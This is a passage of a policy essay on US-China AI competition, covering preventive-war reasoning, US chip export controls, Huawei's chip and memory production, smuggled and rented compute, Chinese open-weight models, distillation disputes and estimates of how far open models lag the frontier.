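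On 11 November, after an autumn of rapid AI advances, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Governments could agree to exchange views on risks and benefits whether they expected AGI next year or never. The incident channel may matter more. If one country's AI system accidentally caused damage in the other, a quick explanation could stop officials from mistaking the accident for an attack. A government that had decided to resist a rival's project could also use the channel to warn the rival to stop.

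### Whether disbelief keeps the peace

If China's leaders do not think that AI could overpower them, they have no reason to risk a war over it. Some simple arithmetic shows how much their doubts matter. Let *p* be the probability that a state assigns to being overpowered, *V* what it would then lose, and *c* the cost of a preventive war that would remove the danger. Attacking makes sense only if

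*p* × *V* > *c*.

Patell and Guest derive a condition of this kind for one of their three doubts, whether a leader that now seems restrained will remain so. The condition extends easily to all three. Suppose a government sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain one if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it. The chance of all three is one in eight, so war is worthwhile only if it would do less than an eighth of the harm that defeat would.

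The peace is also fragile because the three probabilities are multiplied. If each rises from 50 to 90 percent, the overall probability rises from 12.5 to about 73 percent. One impressive demonstration could raise all three estimates together, much as AlphaGo changed what Chinese military researchers wrote about. A government could then become alarmed quickly, leaving little time for diplomacy. But CNAS also notes that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight, in which case no single event would change a government's mind.

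A government that doubts the threat can still have smaller motives for sabotage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other even though both would gain from cooperating. Mutual sabotage is the equilibrium even in the simplest version of the model, and adding AI-designed "wonder weapons" makes the instability worse. If the model is right, a government that doubted such weapons would have less reason to sabotage its rival, but it would still have some.

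The two governments may also disagree about whether to take AGI seriously. If American officials do and Chinese leaders do not, China might continue what it regards as ordinary industrial policy while the United States considers bombing Chinese data centres. China's disbelief would not reassure the United States, and might leave China unprepared for an attack.

Rival governments that don't believe in the threat also won't resist it, which is a problem for anyone relying on them to prevent dominance. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, warned in December 2025 about what might happen if China came to believe in AGI after all: "the later you are to a thing, the higher the cost". A government that changed its mind during an intelligence recursion might have to choose between attacking the leader and accepting whatever terms the leader offered.

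## China's chips and computing power under US export controls

China is building a chip industry that does not depend on the United States, whatever its leaders believe about AGI. This is the main current example of internal balancing, although China would have done some of it anyway. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay by the American AI company, notes that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and state chip fund years before the United States restricted sales of AI chips. The restrictions gave Beijing a stronger reason to continue but made the work much harder.

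### What the controls block

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, traces the controls to 2019, when the United States began restricting China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Commerce Department also restricted advanced AI chips. American officials wanted to deny Chinese companies the compute to train and run frontier models, for both military and civilian use. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, then designed slower versions for China, and the department tightened the limits in 2023. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data, because Chinese companies were buying it abroad for their own chips.

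The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened these rules. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it relented in July. Late that year Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter and announced in November that it had stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's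 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed a large legal gap. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent abroad the chips they could not import. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands, so the rule also covers much smaller projects. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have ninety days to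 get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Another part gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is exempt. In 2024 Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used another company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips.

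### Chip design and fabrication

Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestically produced AI compute. According to Epoch AI, its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 does almost seven times as much as the 950. If the better version of the 950 costs roughly $20,000 and a B300 roughly $40,000, the B300's advantage shrinks to 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that an earlier Ascend had a third of the H100's performance at a third of its price.

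Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each of the next two generations. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, Ma (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months to early 2027. Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch AI expects its advantage per chip to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. The first Ascend likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, is due in late 2028. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

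Manufacturing limits what China's chip designers can do. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower, costs more and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030, because both companies will improve and China is unlikely to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before then.

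SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work. Yield falls exponentially with area, since a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips, which measure 137 square millimetres, work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre pieces would. The Ascend 950 uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, and its predecessor, the 910C, uses two of about 665. At that defect rate, about 35 percent of the 950's pieces and 18 percent of the 910C's would work. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why Huawei would make the pieces smaller even if that reduced performance.

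### Memory

Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else does. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the 2024 restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish its share in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only starting to make HBM at the beginning of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, using memory from four sources:

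| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in during 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these chips use no HBM, a sign that it is in short supply. Huawei sells the 950PR for the stage of running a model in which the chip reads the user's input, because that stage involves a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched. The chip is less suitable for writing the answer, which requires reading the model's parameters from memory over and over.

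SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei could then make about a million H100s' worth of compute a year with Chinese HBM alone, only about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. By then, memory supply would no longer be the only constraint. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would rise from about threefold to ninefold.

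### Packaging and networking

Packaging joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into a single device. Huawei depends on it because SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the fourfold gain planned between the Ascend 950 and the 970 has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, but a larger package has more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon.

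Huawei is probably most competitive in the number of chips it can connect in one system. Its current system links 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026. With 8,192 chips, however, not every chip can communicate with every other at full speed, so performance depends on how well software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge its performance.

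Huawei is relying on LogicFolding for the 2030s, a technique that stacks layers of processing circuits. It reports that a phone chip using two layers has 54 percent more transistors for its area. Most of the tools that bond the layers fall outside US controls, and Chinese demand for them is growing. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such tools, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But a stacked chip is more likely to have a defect. In Epoch AI's yield example, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, compared with only about 1 percent of two-layer chips made from 800-square-millimetre pieces. The first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack denser layers.

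### Software, electricity and money

Huawei's software for programming its chips, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This weakness may fade sooner than the others, because Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to use Ascends, and they find faults and report them to Huawei. Nvidia improved its software in much the same way, with help from American AI companies.

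Electricity is China's strongest input to computing power. China generates more than twice as much power as the United States, where Egan lists permitting and energy among the main constraints on data centres. Cheap power lets China run less efficient chips, and more of them, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

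The chip industry is not short of public money either. Egan puts the state's main chip fund at close to $100 billion. But Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese AI developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they have much less to spend on hardware even when they can find a seller. Still, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

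### China's share of the world's compute

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic per second. Both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* use this measure. Total output is then

number of chips × H100-equivalents per chip.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips average about 0.59 H100-equivalents each, for a 2026 total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips average about 3.9 each, for a total of 23 million. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, each nearly seven times as powerful, so Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Closing only one of these gaps would leave Huawei far behind. It would reach 15 percent of Nvidia's total computing power if it made as many chips without improving them, and about 25 percent if it matched Nvidia's performance per chip without making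 more.

Comparing chips by theoretical arithmetic speed probably overstates Huawei's performance, because its weaker software probably means that its chips achieve less of that speed. The comparison also leaves out memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Counting only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI expects the total bandwidth of Huawei's output to be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028, about three times Huawei's share of arithmetic.

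China's share of all AI compute is larger than Huawei's output suggests, because China has also imported many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Smuggled chips would add roughly 3 percentage points. A newer estimate from October 2026, based on customs records, is that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. The best current estimate of China's share is therefore 8 to 10 percent, before counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025.

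To keep its share of the world's AI computing power, China has to grow as fast as everyone else. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Huawei's output is expected to less than double, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. Unless imports or other Chinese designers make up the difference, China's share will fall even while its own industry grows quickly. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up with demand.

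### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Smuggled chips may make up about a third of the compute inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first started with court cases and press investigations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. The second used reports on the number of sellers in China's grey market and the size of their deals. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close, but nobody knows whether investigators detect a tenth of the smuggling or most of it.

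In the largest known smuggling case, US prosecutors charged people connected with Supermicro, an American server maker, with sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that ordered far more than it could use and passed most of them to brokers supplying China. Trade statistics provide independent evidence of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

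Renting compute abroad may have become more important to Chinese companies than smuggling chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. That would buy 1.1 million to 1.6 million B300s at $40,000 each, although the revenue also covers other equipment and not all of the chips would have served Chinese customers. Even so, Chinese companies may have been about to rent far more compute abroad than Huawei can make at home.

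If the new rule works, it could therefore matter more than anything Huawei does in the next two years. That depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary that hides its ownership, or spread its work across providers that each stay below the threshold. The United States has struggled to stop even the physical smuggling of large servers.

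### China's counter-pressure

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car factories soon ran short of magnets. In July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the return of H20 sales to a deal on magnets. China announced much wider controls in October, including case-by-case review of rare earths for making advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies' subsidiaries.

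This form of pressure works within weeks, much faster than building a factory, and it has probably won concessions on chips. But it does not by itself improve Chinese AI, and each use gives other countries more reason to build their own refineries. It is best understood as deterrence by punishment, in which China can harm the United States in response to tighter controls but succeeds only if the United States decides that the harm is too great.

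Beijing has also limited purchases of chips that Washington allowed China to buy. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again, and it refused most deliveries of the H200. In August 2026 it approved the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, the two allowances together would provide almost a quarter as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. A government that expected a decisive contest over AI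 within two years would be unlikely to make that choice.

### Two readings of the controls

Anthropic argues that the controls work and should go further. If the United States and its allies close the remaining routes to American chips and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic also argues that better algorithms cannot make up for China's shortage of chips, because researchers need compute to discover them and gain more from them when they have more chips. AI systems that help design their successors would strengthen this effect. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls, so its forecast deserves some suspicion, but Epoch AI's separate work on chips supports the claim that China is far behind in compute.

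A simple calculation shows that the forecast is at least plausible. Egan cites research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability about every eight months. Suppose that a follower has *k* times less compute than the leader and is equal in every other respect. It will be able to train today's leading model in

8 × log₂ *k* months.

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which the formula converts to a delay of roughly 23 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would raise the ratio to about eleven, which gives 28 months. But the gap in late 2026 was at most about nine months, which would correspond to China having a little under half of America's compute.

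China is doing better than its stock of chips would suggest. Anthropic attributes this to rented chips and distillation. Total compute may also be a poor guide, because American companies use much of theirs to serve customers, and a Chinese company needs only enough to train one good model. If that is the main reason, closing the loopholes will lengthen the US lead by less than Anthropic expects.

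On the second reading, the controls are helping China build a supply chain that the United States will not be able to restrict. Liang and Li say in *China's AI chip swarm hits mass scale* (DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication) that the controls are speeding up China's shift to its own data-centre chips, which now come from more than a dozen brands. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's largest source of AI compute. It is also looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Egan, who favours controls, warns that Chinese investment could eventually create a viable alternative beyond American control.

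These claims are compatible, since the first is mostly about the years to 2030 and the second is about the years after. Controls could widen the gap in compute for five years and also ensure that China eventually makes everything itself. The disagreement is over what China would have done without the controls. It was already spending heavily on chips before 2022, which suggests that the controls did not start its effort to make its own. But Chinese AI companies would surely have bought fewer Ascends if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

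The H200 episode counts against one popular version of the second reading, that selling China more chips would keep it dependent on American supply. The United States offered the chips, and Beijing turned most of them away to protect demand for Chinese-made ones. The offer may have come too late, after earlier controls had convinced Chinese leaders that American supply was unreliable. In that case the controls did speed up China's independence, but relaxing them now would not reverse it.

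Better evidence should arrive in 2027. The ninety-day period for foreign data centres ends in February, and models trained after that will show how much Chinese companies needed rented chips. If the gap in ability grows to a year or more, Anthropic's account will look much stronger, although a simultaneous crackdown on distillation would make it hard to tell which measure was responsible. If the second reading is right, CXMT will meet or beat its expected 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027, and a Chinese company will train a near-frontier model entirely on Chinese chips. Also, if China's share of world compute holds steady after smuggling and renting decline, Chinese factories must be replacing the computing power lost to the controls.

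### How soon the build-up could limit a leader

Chinese chips are unlikely to stop an American company or the US government from pulling far ahead before 2030. Epoch AI found that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If AI systems took over AI research before 2030, the leader could run many more of them than China could, so China's shortage of compute would hurt it most when it most needed to catch up.

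China's outlook for 2030 is better, though still far from equality. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese HBM production grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

How much China's computing power limits an AI leader depends on what China needs it for. It might be enough to search China's own software for flaws before an attacker found them, or to run capable models throughout its armed forces, since neither task requires as many chips as the United States has. It would not be enough to win a race to train the best model. Slower AI progress would therefore help China by giving its chip factories time to grow and by keeping the leader's models from making those defences obsolete.

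## Open-weight models and the spread of AI capability

While China builds up its chip industry, its companies are giving away some of their best models. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the trained parameters that determine how the model responds. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and calls it the largest open-weight model so far. Developers anywhere may download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it.

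### What a trailing state gains

The leading state would lose a lot by releasing its best model. A trailing state such as China gives the leader little by releasing its own, because the leader already has a better one. Other countries gain much more, since those that could never train such a model can now use one only months behind the frontier. The release therefore narrows the leader's advantage over most of the world, but not over China, which already had the model. American companies can also borrow any good ideas in it. According to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026), AI developers around the world adopted DeepSeek's work on mixture-of-experts, a design that saves computing by using only part of the model for each piece of text.

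Open weights also make it harder for the leader to threaten to cut off other countries' access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). A day later, the Chinese company Z.ai released a large open model, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Washington lifted the controls on Fable within weeks, but foreign customers had seen that it could cut them off. Neither Washington nor Beijing can take back an open model that a company has already downloaded. This may be the most useful way open weights limit a leader, and it works even if the open model is noticeably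 worse than the leader's.

Cheap models could also reduce the leader's income. Moonshot charged a third of Fable 5's price for access to K3, and it has to compete with anyone else who runs K3, which should push the price towards the cost of hardware and electricity. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

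If enough customers switched to Chinese open models, American companies would have less to spend on chips and research. There is little sign of this yet. Anthropic reported in May that businesses were adopting these models more slowly than closed frontier models. The Chinese models' discount is also smaller than people often assume. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price for K3's successor at $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on five of seven benchmarks, but DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53 percent below the OpenAI model's to 41 percent above it.

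### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to figures Xinhua published in July. China's industry ministry puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. Download counts exaggerate use, because one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times and many people download a model only to try it.

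Data on use are better but cover a small part of the market. People's Daily reports that users of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, put 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models in the week of 9 to 15 November. It adds that Chinese models had by then led the service for 29 weeks in a row, and that China uses more than 500 trillion tokens a day at home. OpenRouter's weekly total for Chinese models is therefore about 3 percent of what China itself uses in a week. OpenRouter probably also attracts developers who compare prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

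Singapore is the clearest case of a foreign government building on a Chinese model. In late 2025, its national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages that is based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* reports quick uptake of Chinese models in Africa and Latin America, and more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that outside developers have derived from Qwen. Chinese models are popular in the United States too. Just Security (2026) published a complaint that their spread among American firms is displacing domestic open-source developers.

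Alibaba benefits when outsiders find faults in Qwen, write software for it and train engineers to use it. Those engineers may then find it easier to buy Alibaba's cloud services than to switch. But downloads are a poor measure of political influence. Singapore's use of Qwen does not make it China's ally, and Singapore could rebuild its Qwen-based model on an American or European one if a better one became available.

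### A state strategy or a commercial one

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into this. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed, and Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese policy documents do show a steady interest in supporting poorer countries with AI, which the Jamestown Foundation finds in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and in a recent eight-point plan from the state planning agency.

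The companies have their own reasons to publish weights. DeepSeek's success showed Chinese start-ups that an open release attracts investors and talented staff. Webster adds that a company short of chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets customers run the model on their own hardware, so the company needs fewer chips. American export controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that now worry American companies.

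Investors have so far rewarded the open-weight strategy. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July, according to CAISI (2026). Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told People's Daily that developers worldwide now use Chinese open models as a standard for evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that a wide range of companies make these models and that they have different plans for making money, none of which is certain to last.

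Commercial motives seem to explain most of the releases. Beijing could have stopped them but chose not to, because they embarrassed Washington and made China look generous while the state gave up little. By Brooks and Wohlforth's strict definition, most of the releases are not balancing, since the companies would probably have made them anyway. The motive does not change the effect on an American leader, but it does affect how long the releases will continue. A company will stop when it can earn more from a closed model, and the government will block releases when officials decide a model is too valuable or too dangerous to share.

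### Beijing's move towards restriction

Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving toward keeping their best models closed. K3 is a large exception, and Alibaba has promised to publish Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all have closed models as well as open ones, and the government has become more cautious.

Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system for releasing open-source AI at a roundtable in May. Developers would file a simple form for basic tools and go through a security review for more advanced ones. The state would bar the most sensitive models from public release or confine them to China. Over the following weeks, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that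 officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos to attack Chinese software.

On 16 October the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine and not aimed at any country. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Stan draws on a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which said the list covers large models that meet any of these conditions:

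- more than 10²⁶ operations of computing in training
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- ability among the top ten models in the world

China's draft export rules would require companies to register before exporting a listed technology, and would ban the export of any model trained on what China classes as "core data". DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission for open release. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website or app, because the draft covers only transfers of the technology itself.

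The top-ten condition matters most for counterbalancing because it applies to the models that would do most to spread frontier ability and, unlike the other two thresholds, rises with the frontier. Registration could turn out to be a formality, since Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November even though the model is built on K3 and so exceeds the size threshold. But Beijing would now have a legal way to hold back the next model, and The Wire China (2026) published the argument that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. If so, China will release its models less freely as they become more important to the balance of power.

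### Distillation

A company that distils a stronger model trains its own model on the stronger model's answers to many questions, which saves much of the work of collecting good examples and finding out what to teach. The company still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

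Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access rules and those of other American companies, and systematically harvesting the models' answers. It says the laboratories also use American models as research tools to speed up their own AI work. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies.

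China rejects the accusations. After American officials threatened sanctions in July, its Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused the United States of politicising technology and stigmatising Chinese companies on groundless pretexts. The ministry responded to the September warning within a day, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

American companies would profit from a crackdown, so their account needs some independent support. Anthropic cites two admissions that are awkward for Beijing. An article in a Chinese state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" that the country's AI laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut. It is much harder to estimate how many months distillation saves. Chinese companies also have very good researchers, and K3's designers published a new method for handling long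 texts that they could not have got by copying answers.

Distillation can only copy what appears in the stronger model's answers to users. The Decoder suggests this might explain why K3 does so much worse at hacking than at ordinary coding. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which would leave a distiller with few examples to learn from. Distillation also can't copy a model that its developer never offers to the public. A state could get around these limits by stealing the weights, which would give it a complete copy of even an unreleased model.

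### How far behind released models are

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported the newest figure, which favors China: on 4 December, it said that K3.1 Pro had matched an American closed model within 93 days. However, the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on another index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it was only three points behind the leader on that index and ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Newer American models presumably widened the gap. The gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release and grows after the next American one, so an average over several months is more informative.

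Epoch AI calculated the average lag between open-weight models and the leading model for January to May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. This method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of repeated resamplings of the test scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

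Other tests give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, and finds a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's average has grown slightly, however, so it would be unwise to claim a trend in either direction.

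Developers can also tune their models to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 also drew on some private tests. Six months is a reasonable estimate of the usual lag, though the true lag is more likely longer than shorter.

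Running a free model still takes expensive hardware. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the model fills 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one copy takes 35 of them. Storing the parameters less precisely could halve that number, but the mixture-of-experts design does not reduce it, because the whole model has to stay in memory. Webster says the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Most governments could afford that, but far fewer could afford to run such a model throughout their economy and armed forces. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so it could run many more copies of K3 than China could.

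The models Chinese companies release may also lack the abilities that matter most in a conflict. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) before publishing the weights. Skilled users might restore some of this ability with further training. Unless they do, a small country worried about an American cyberweapon would get less help from the published model than China could get from the original.

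### The models a leader keeps to itself

Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap, because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Chinese companies had no ordinary way to use or distil it. Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025.

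The true gap depends on how long each side holds its models back:

true gap = public gap + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model on 1 December that equals one an American company released on 1 June. The public gap is six months. Now suppose the American company had finished its model on 1 February and used it privately for four months, while the Chinese company finished its own on 1 November. The American company then had that level of ability nine months before the Chinese company did. If the American company had instead used its model privately for a year before the June release, the true gap would be seventeen months, although the public gap would still be six.

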